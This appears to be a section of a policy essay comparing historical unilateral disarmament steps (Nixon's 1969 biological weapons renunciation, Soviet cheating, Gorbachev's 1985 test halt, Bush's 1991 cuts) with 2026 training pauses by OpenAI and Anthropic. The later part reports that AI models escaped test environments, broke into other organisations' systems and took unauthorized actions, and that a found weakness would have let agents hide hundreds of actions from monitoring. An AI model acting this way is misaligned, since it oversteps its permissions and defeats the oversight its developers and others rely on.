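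Nixon also had political reasons for giving up biological weapons. His government faced criticism at home and abroad for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. About 5,000 scientists had signed a petition against the herbicides, and open-air tests of nerve agents had alarmed the public. The renunciation answered part of this criticism while sacrificing little military capability. Nixon treated it as a military and political question rather than an ethical one, and declassified documents suggest he was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed.

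Secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds it plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, the renunciation was partly an attempt to persuade those countries, misleadingly, that the weapons weren't worth having. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it had a selfish reason to discourage a cheap alternative.

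### The treaty and the secret programme

The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities to other uses. The press reported this widely, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. The two superpowers then agreed on a text for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. They signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

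Their text was weaker than the British one. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a submission to the US Congress, that the text left out both a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. Without those provisions, a country that suspected another of cheating had no right to inspect it.

Leitenberg writes that at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Scientists were to use new molecular genetics techniques to make germs hardier, deadlier and more resistant to vaccines and antibiotics. The work took place at 40 to 50 facilities, many run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make biological agents if war seemed likely, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons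 within a year of the order.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* by Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), the fullest history of the subject, counts 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff over the programme's whole 65 years, so not all of them were breaking the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* describes capabilities far beyond those of any other known programme, including genetically altered germs that resisted antibiotics. But Leitenberg found that the 1990 stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains, so nearly 20 years of cheating had added mainly knowledge and factories rather than new weapons ready for use.

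People who had worked on the programme exposed it. CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, identifies the first major defector as Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes and fled to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

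His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992 under American pressure and promised to end the programme, but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected that autumn. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American inspectors into its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia could tell whether they were still working on weapons.

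The discovery of Soviet cheating was one reason the treaty's members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add inspections. President George W. Bush's administration rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The treaty still had no standing verification system in December 2025, according to *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025).

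### What the United States lost

Sceptics of a lone pause can point to these events. The United States stopped and showed that it had stopped, while its rival promised to do the same and lied for about 20 years. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece against proposals to halt AI development, makes the general claim that "unilateral disarmament does not work".

The opposite reading is that the deception did the United States very little harm. The Soviet Union designed its biological weapons for medium-range bombers, which could not reach any American state except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. American nuclear weapons deterred an attack in any case. After the defections, the United States did not resume making biological weapons, which suggests that its government still saw no need for them.

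Nixon's decision helped build momentum for the Biological Weapons Convention, which for more than 20 years was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. The Swedish ambassador Alva Myrdal said in 1970 that the American step was the only true disarmament since the Second World War.

This defence works better for the United States than for its allies. Western Europe and China were within range of the Soviet weapons, and people there faced a danger that Americans mostly did not. Still, the sceptics would need to show that an American biological arsenal would have made anyone safer. It could have protected Europeans from Soviet germs only through the threat of retaliation, which nuclear weapons already provided.

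### Whether American restraint encouraged the cheating

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to between 1969 and 1971, so it probably came after Nixon's announcement. The timing suggests that Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to take the lead in a field the Americans had just left.

The evidence for other causes is better. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had such a programme. By around 1970 it was also far behind in biology. Soviet scientists wanted to bring in genetic engineering and found they could get support for it by playing what Zilinskas calls "the military card". They would have had that motive whatever Nixon did, and if the American programme had continued, they could have made an even stronger case by pointing to it.

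The American government may also have undermined its own announcement. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of these messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year.

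Historians disagree about the effect of the false reports, and one of them has given two different assessments. Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that the reports may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based his conclusion on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. Both assessments could be true, since the reports might have persuaded officials to make more anthrax without being the reason they broke the treaty.

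If the reports did matter, Soviet leaders expanded their programme because they thought the Americans had not stopped. The renunciation would then have failed because the Soviets didn't believe it, not because they believed it and took advantage. Better evidence might not have helped. Sergei Rogov, who headed a Russian institute that studies the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

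American restraint may have made cheating easier indirectly. Having already given up its biological weapons, the United States had little left to offer in exchange for inspections and not much reason to insist on them. Both governments also seem to have treated the talks as a step toward negotiations on nuclear weapons, which they considered more important. As a result, a country could violate the treaty with little risk of being caught. But the Soviet Union might well have refused inspections even if the United States had kept its weapons to bargain with.

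An earlier section argued that a follower slows down when the leader stops producing things to copy, but the Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the American one ended, even though Soviet biologists had copied a great deal from it. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a precursor in the American programme before 1969, and that the US Defense Department had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. Soviet biologists already had the American ideas and could add techniques from genetics, which was advancing quickly in civilian laboratories. A country following a paused AI leader would similarly keep what it had already copied, and could go on learning from open research elsewhere.

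Historians have established that the Soviet programme existed, that it was enormous and that Soviet leaders lied about it, but they can't yet say with confidence why those leaders wanted it. Zilinskas reports that all the documents from the time remain classified, and that the military officers and officials in charge have spoken only to deny that the programme existed or was offensive. Most of what is known comes from Biopreparat employees, who were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. The evidence best supports the view that American restraint failed to prevent the cheating. Little evidence suggests that this restraint caused the cheating, though it may have made inspections harder to get.

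### How closely AI resembles biological weapons

In 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought had little military use. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes them as easy to make but hard to use, because they can infect the attacker too. American leaders expect far more of AI. Nixon's decision is therefore weak evidence that a government would give up AI development unilaterally, and a country that did so would have more to lose if its rival carried on.

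The commercial stakes are also very different, because no company depended on selling anthrax, whereas AI developers have to keep improving their models to keep their customers. Commercial value can also make an agreement harder to check. Giordano argues that as biotechnology has become economically important, governments have gained a reason to prefer rules that sound strict but involve little intrusive inspection. Governments with large AI industries have the same incentive.

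AI development is probably harder to hide than biological weapons production. The equipment for brewing beer can also make biological weapons, and Lewis recalls that the United States once bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons production. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of scarce chips, which gives inspectors more to look for. But a rival in AI would not need to hide its work for nearly as long. More than 17 years passed between the signing of the convention and the first major defection, while China could overtake a halted United States in roughly six to 13 months, according to the estimates given earlier.

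Nixon's reason for renouncing biological weapons would fit AI quite well. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which would affect the country that used them as well as its enemy. Soviet leaders knew about the danger too. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, unknowingly caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two people. All three died. The Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away, and the work continued.

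This weakens the hope that China would stop developing AI simply because it is dangerous to China. A government may respond to an accident by moving the work somewhere safer. But Soviet officials could contain plague. A government that thought it might permanently lose control of its AI would have a much stronger reason to stop, because moving the work would not contain the danger.

The United States also kept a powerful deterrent in 1969. It would still have that deterrent if it paused AI development, but the deterrent would be less useful against hacking or rapidly self-improving AI.

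Nixon kept a defensive programme after renouncing biological weapons in 1969, and some Russian scholars still maintain that the United States went on researching the weapons. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a laboratory is growing a germ to make a vaccine or a weapon. Similarly, a paused AI company would want to continue alignment research, which often requires experiments on its most capable models, and rivals might suspect that it was using this work to make the models more capable.

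### The nuclear test halt of 1985

Bidgood and Revill set the renunciation of 1969 beside two steps involving nuclear weapons. The next table compares the three cases.

| Step | What stopped | What the rival did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1969 | Offensive biological weapons | Signed a ban and secretly broke it | Still in force |
| Soviet Union, 1985 | All nuclear tests | Carried out more than 20 tests | About 19 months |
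| United States, 1991 | Many short-range nuclear weapons and several missile programmes | Announced similar cuts within about a week | No fixed term, and never part of a binding treaty |

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He first said the halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The United States didn't join, but he extended the halt several times. It ended only after an American test in February 1987.

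President Ronald Reagan's administration refused for several reasons. It was in the middle of a nuclear build-up begun in 1981, and it suspected Gorbachev wanted to obstruct its planned missile defences. Reagan also thought the Soviet Union had just completed its own tests. He told reporters that the Soviets "don't have any more to do", so a joint halt would have prevented the United States from catching up.

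American officials also remembered that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had stopped tests in 1958, then abruptly resumed them three years later. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 28 July and announced his own halt to the world the next day, which looked to Washington like propaganda. The suspicion was partly justified. A Soviet document prepared for a summit in 1986 describes how limits on testing could hold back American weapons in areas where the United States was ahead.

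The halt still seems to have done some good. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and in 1988 the countries carried out a joint experiment in verifying tests. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of nuclear explosions. Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's halt helped revive the subject. They also quote the political scientist Alan Collins, who argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce Western distrust. But relations were improving for other reasons too, so it is hard to say how much the halt contributed.

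We also can't learn much from this case about what a country gives up by stopping. If Reagan was right that the Soviet Union had finished its tests, Gorbachev gave up very little by not testing for 19 months.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within days, but it left American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead regardless.

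On 5 October, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and mines, take weapons off its ships and place 503 intercontinental missiles on lower alert. Some of his officials doubted that Bush was sincere. The expected savings may have helped persuade them, because the Soviet economy was in crisis and one official estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush and Yeltsin announced further reductions in January 1992.

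These promises never became a treaty, and short-range nuclear weapons still have no legally binding limits. Moscow also didn't take up all of Bush's proposals. But the cuts went much further than either country could have negotiated in a week, and they helped prepare the way for another treaty on long-range weapons and for joint work on nuclear security.

Gorbachev's reply also included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. The offer was much the same as in 1985, but this time it prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill for an American halt. Bush signed it into law in October 1992, and Bidgood and Revill report that the United States has not resumed testing since. The comparison with 1985 is imperfect, because the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the time the bill became law.

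### What makes a rival more likely to respond

Bidgood and Revill attribute the different results to several connected factors, which they don't rank:

- whether the rival believes that the country is sincere;
- whether weapons development is accelerating or has levelled off;
- how much pressure governments face at home, including pressure to save money;
- how well the two countries already get on.

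By 1991 both countries had largely completed their nuclear build-ups, and their leaders trusted each other after cooperating against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It may also have helped that an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev on the morning of Bush's offer, and that Bush phoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill recommend similar private contact to governments considering such a step today. They also advise acting when the rival is at a similar stage of development, and choosing measures that are costly and difficult to reverse.

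On most of these points, an American AI pause now would resemble Gorbachev's halt of 1985 more than Bush's cuts of 1991. AI capabilities are rising quickly, China is trying to catch up and the two governments distrust each other. If the United States stopped just after its laboratories had finished a new generation of models, Chinese officials could make the same complaint Reagan did. This is a problem for Lifland's proposal to signal seriousness to China with an early American pause. The signal would be more likely to work if American officials discussed the pause privately with Beijing first.

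The advice about reversibility creates a dilemma, because an easily reversed pause limits the damage if the rival cheats but also gives the rival less reason to believe that the pause is real. A laboratory can restart training quickly, so a pause in training isn't very convincing evidence of good intentions. The United States could give stronger evidence by dismantling data centres or selling its chips, but it would then be much worse off if China carried on.

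Bidgood and Revill's study also includes short contributions on more recent cases. In 2019 Russia declared that it would not deploy certain intermediate-range missiles, but it has since abandoned this policy because other countries did not match it. The researcher Dmitry Stefanovich thinks the policy slowed the European arms race somewhat while it lasted. In a contribution on India and Pakistan, Rabia Akhtar argues that one-sided steps may be useful mainly for buying time and signalling that a country does not want to escalate, even when no agreement follows. Both arguments count against the futility claim, though neither contributor measures the size of these benefits.

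The most recent success began in 2022, when the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites and leave debris in orbit. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on such tests later that year, and by 2025 Italy had proposed discussing a legally binding version. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a country stopping alone and others following. But the United States gave up only one destructive kind of test, a much smaller sacrifice than halting a whole field of research.

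### A treaty with members missing

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is evidence about agreements that some countries refuse to join. Since 1970 it has allowed five recognised nuclear powers to keep their weapons, while its other members commit not to acquire any. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent. Free Beacon replies that four more countries have obtained nuclear weapons since the treaty was ratified, and that others may follow.

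India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test. Most historians think Israel had already built a bomb when the treaty took effect, so perhaps only three of these four countries became nuclear powers after that. Either number is small compared with the number of countries that could have built nuclear weapons in the past half-century, but it doesn't show how many would have done so without the treaty.

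Free Beacon gives most of the credit to American power. It argues that allies such as South Korea and Japan went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them, and that both are reconsidering now that they are less sure. This may well be right. If so, an AI agreement would need to offer countries that hold back some protection against those that don't, perhaps including access to the leading models or help with cyber defence.

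The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts against the idea that restraint is worthless unless everyone takes part. Most members kept their promises even though a few countries stayed out. South Korea and Japan, for example, still have no nuclear weapons two decades after North Korea's first test.

There are two reasons not to apply this record too directly to an AI pause. First, the leading nuclear powers never stopped. A comparable AI agreement would let the United States and China continue while other countries promised not to start, so the nuclear record offers little evidence about what happens when a leader halts. Second, an extra nuclear power adds to the danger without making a catastrophe certain. If a single developer outside an AI agreement could lose control of a system that threatened everyone, the agreement would give much less protection than a nuclear agreement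 with a similar gap.

Lewis thinks an AI agreement would have limited value without China, but he also warns that Chinese leaders might enter negotiations mainly to hold back the United States. He writes that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. So a treaty can include every important country and still restrain some of them much more than others.

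### What can be learned from so few cases

Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three examples are too few to support general conclusions. All three involve the same two governments during the Cold War, and none involves a company. Although rivals matched one of the three renunciations, one in three is not a meaningful estimate of the probability that China would match an American pause.

The choice of cases also makes one-sided restraint seem more successful than it has been. Historians tend to study the steps that led to a treaty or a summit, for example, and to overlook those that nobody answered. Undetected cheating is also missing from the record. If Pasechnik and Alibek had not defected and exposed the Soviet program, the 1972 convention might still seem to show that the Soviet Union had followed the American example.

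A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Gorbachev's response in 1991 shows that a rival will sometimes match a step it was free to ignore. But a rival can also sign an agreement, watch the other side destroy its weapons, and keep developing its own, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows.

None of the three cases can test the danger claim in the form that worries most opponents of an AI pause, because each country gave up something it could easily do without. The United States thought biological weapons were of little use, the Soviet Union may have had no more tests to run in 1985, and the weapons that Bush withdrew in 1991 had lost much of their purpose as the Cold War ended.

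## What happened when companies paused in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work on frontier models without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Unlike the governments in the previous section, which mostly gave up weapons they could do without, these companies gave up development time when no company led by more than a few months. Their pauses are the most direct evidence on whether a company that stops alone falls behind and whether anyone follows it.

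### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The year began with a step away from pausing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more dangerous. The original version relied on if-then commitments. If a model had a certain capability, Anthropic would delay development or release until it had certain safeguards ready. The policy had escape clauses, but the duty to stop didn't normally depend on how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was.

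Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that duty. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on reports about the risks from Anthropic's models and on specifying the safeguards the whole industry would need to keep those risks low.

The old version required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were weak, while the new one requires a pause only if Anthropic is also well ahead of its competitors. The reasoning is the same as in the danger claim. But the leading American companies are so closely matched that Anthropic may rarely have a lead it considers significant.

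The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt the company, along with its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the list and Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei cited costly decisions as counterexamples, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

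Some defenders of the new policy say that if-then commitments were never mainly about voluntary pauses. They argue that governments could more easily require a safeguard by law if many developers had adopted it, even if no company was certain to keep its promise. That may have been the plan, but early descriptions of these commitments included a promise to delay development where necessary. Lawmakers also have less to copy when a promise lapses under competitive pressure.

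*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, calls the conditional promise Anthropic made in June "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse to pause. But Anthropic did stop some of its work in the months after it dropped its unconditional promise.

### What stopped and what continued

Most of the year's pauses came after AI models escaped the environments where companies were testing or training them and broke into other organisations' systems. The next table lists the pauses, including delayed releases, which companies also call pacing. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

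| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | General release of Mythos | Development, and use by selected customers | About four months |
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models meant for release | Research that met new security rules | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August |
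| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier RL environments | Other training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Tests of its defences | 11 days |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Frontier training, from 1 October | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

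In July, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On 18 August, OpenAI published the details of the two-week halt to RL in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

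OpenAI stopped only part of its work even on Astra, the upcoming model that worried it most. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached the critical level of cybersecurity risk, at which it had promised to halt development unless it had adequate safeguards. It continued the work that met its stricter rules and stopped the rest until it could be moved to safer systems. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether the stricter rules were adequate, which OpenAI judged for itself. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

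OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after the run met the new requirements. Six days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). The run it had held back the longest was for future versions of Astra. So during part of the pause, OpenAI was delaying its next products while preparing to sell Astra.

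The September pause was shorter but covered more. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), didn't announce this until 23 October.

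During that pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave Astra as its example of a model the company was holding back. By then, OpenAI thought frontier models could be trained responsibly only without live internet access.

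Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause on 31 August. It had moved some teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies were pausing some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping".

### Anthropic's steps of November

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

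UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on security, safeguards and alignment, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 other employees. Anthropic had also started training sensitive models on isolated clusters and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

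Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. But it continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait. Anthropic's stock market prospectus of 26 October had already listed a version of the delay as a risk for investors. After the company went public, Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry.

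The prospectus is also the best evidence for the delay, because a false statement in it could have legal consequences. It said that Anthropic had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed. But the prospectus can't show how much sooner the model would have been ready without the delay, since a company may schedule a training run for November and then be unable to start it on time.

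### Whether the companies lost their place

Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second halt and ten days after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. It released two more models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but it is a weak source that mostly reposts attacks on Amodei's proposals.

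These releases support the premise that others continue when one company stops. They don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage, because a model released in September has usually been in development for months.

It is hard to tell from the rankings whether pausing set OpenAI back. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the research firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its index of model intelligence. Willison reports that this was level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. But Artificial Analysis revised its index on 7 September, and Astra and Fable 5.1 then shared first place. Astra also did far better than Sol on some tests, scoring 100% against 78.5% on one that measures hacking ability.

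The pauses were too short to have a detectable effect on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total. At the usual rate of progress, OpenAI would have lost about one point, which is too little to separate two models. Anthropic would have lost 1.6 points in its six-week pause. Both figures assume that all progress stopped, so the real losses were probably smaller.

By one measure, research at OpenAI doesn't seem to have slowed much. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, around the time of the first pause. By then, the median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run AI agents. The count doesn't distinguish large experiments from small ones, so it could have risen even while the most important runs were on hold.

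The outside evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says the estimate covers well-specified tasks, and that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. At that speed, losing six weeks of progress is like losing about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace, so the delay is a bigger setback than it sounds. But a company that doubles its speed and then waits six weeks still moves faster overall than it did before.

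The Mythos delay is the closest thing to a test of a longer pause. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June. This supports the danger claim's premise that a company can quickly lose its advantage. But Anthropic was at or near the top of the rankings again by September, so the loss didn't last. However, Anthropic kept developing models during the delay, and a company that stopped training for four months might not have recovered so easily.

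There is no sign that China gained much from the pauses, since its estimated lag had, if anything, grown by late November. But stricter American chip controls could have hidden a small gain.

The evidence on whether pausing costs companies money is mixed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. In September, The Times of Israel reported that OpenAI had put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay to pretraining.

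That rise doesn't prove investors welcomed the delay. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew a delay was coming. Still, investors evidently didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

The best-known staff departure of the autumn was a protest against going too fast. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei claims that careful practices help Anthropic recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If Amodei is right, a careful company can win back some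 of what it loses by slowing down, but he gives no numbers.

Nobody can say how the companies would have ranked if none had paused. No comparable company carried on undisturbed, and the government was also causing delays. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The companies also chose when to pause, and may have stopped only the work they could most easily spare.

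These cases show that a leading company can stop some of its training for a few weeks and remain among the leaders, which is roughly what we would expect from the earlier measurements of company leads. None of the training pauses completed by early December lasted close to three months, so we can't infer from them what would happen to a company that stopped for six months.

### What rivals copied

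The clearest case of one company following another concerns outside evaluators. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, whether or not its rivals did the same. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

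Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he didn't commit to any particular policy.

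So a company took a step alone and its main competitor matched it within days, which the futility claim gives no reason to expect. But as Infobae points out, admitting evaluators lets others see what Anthropic does without slowing it down, so when Altman matched that step, OpenAI gave up some privacy but no training time.

Both companies have also struggled to keep the promise in full. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes that neither company was giving evaluators the access an employee would have, partly because of trade secrets. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told The Times of Israel that until the companies make firm public commitments, the arrangement remains voluntary and under their control.

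Outside reviewers have nevertheless found problems that a company might not have announced. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review was a pilot from earlier in 2026, so it may not have resulted from Altman's promise.

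On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei regards it as recommending steps similar to his own. In 17 days, some form of outside scrutiny had gone from one company's commitment to a joint statement by six. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the companies agreed to oversight but not to a slower pace of development. The summer's incidents and pressure from the White House may have influenced them more than Anthropic's example did.

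Staff at the companies had already asked the American government, in an open letter published on 28 July, to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. More than 1,200 people signed the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the option of one.

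The letter shows that support for a joint slowdown extends well beyond one cautious company, but it is poor evidence that one company's pause leads others to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman was already saying the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. The signatories nevertheless repeated the usual objection that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single laboratory from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording.

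It is harder to find a company that paused its training because a rival had. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause 13 days after OpenAI gave details of its own, but both companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations, so either might have stopped some training without the other's example. No such discovery prompted Anthropic's November delay, which makes it a more plausible example, but Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own standards.

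OpenAI responded to that delay within hours but did not adopt one itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise them as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed this a week earlier, so it wasn't simply a reply to Amodei. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

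OpenAI took one new step alone when it decided to publish its perplexity scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. Pachocki admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so rivals can't easily compare their scores with OpenAI's.

The company also said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It gave no figure, and it has an interest in persuading governments to bind its rivals too. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

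## Whether a pause produces safety knowledge

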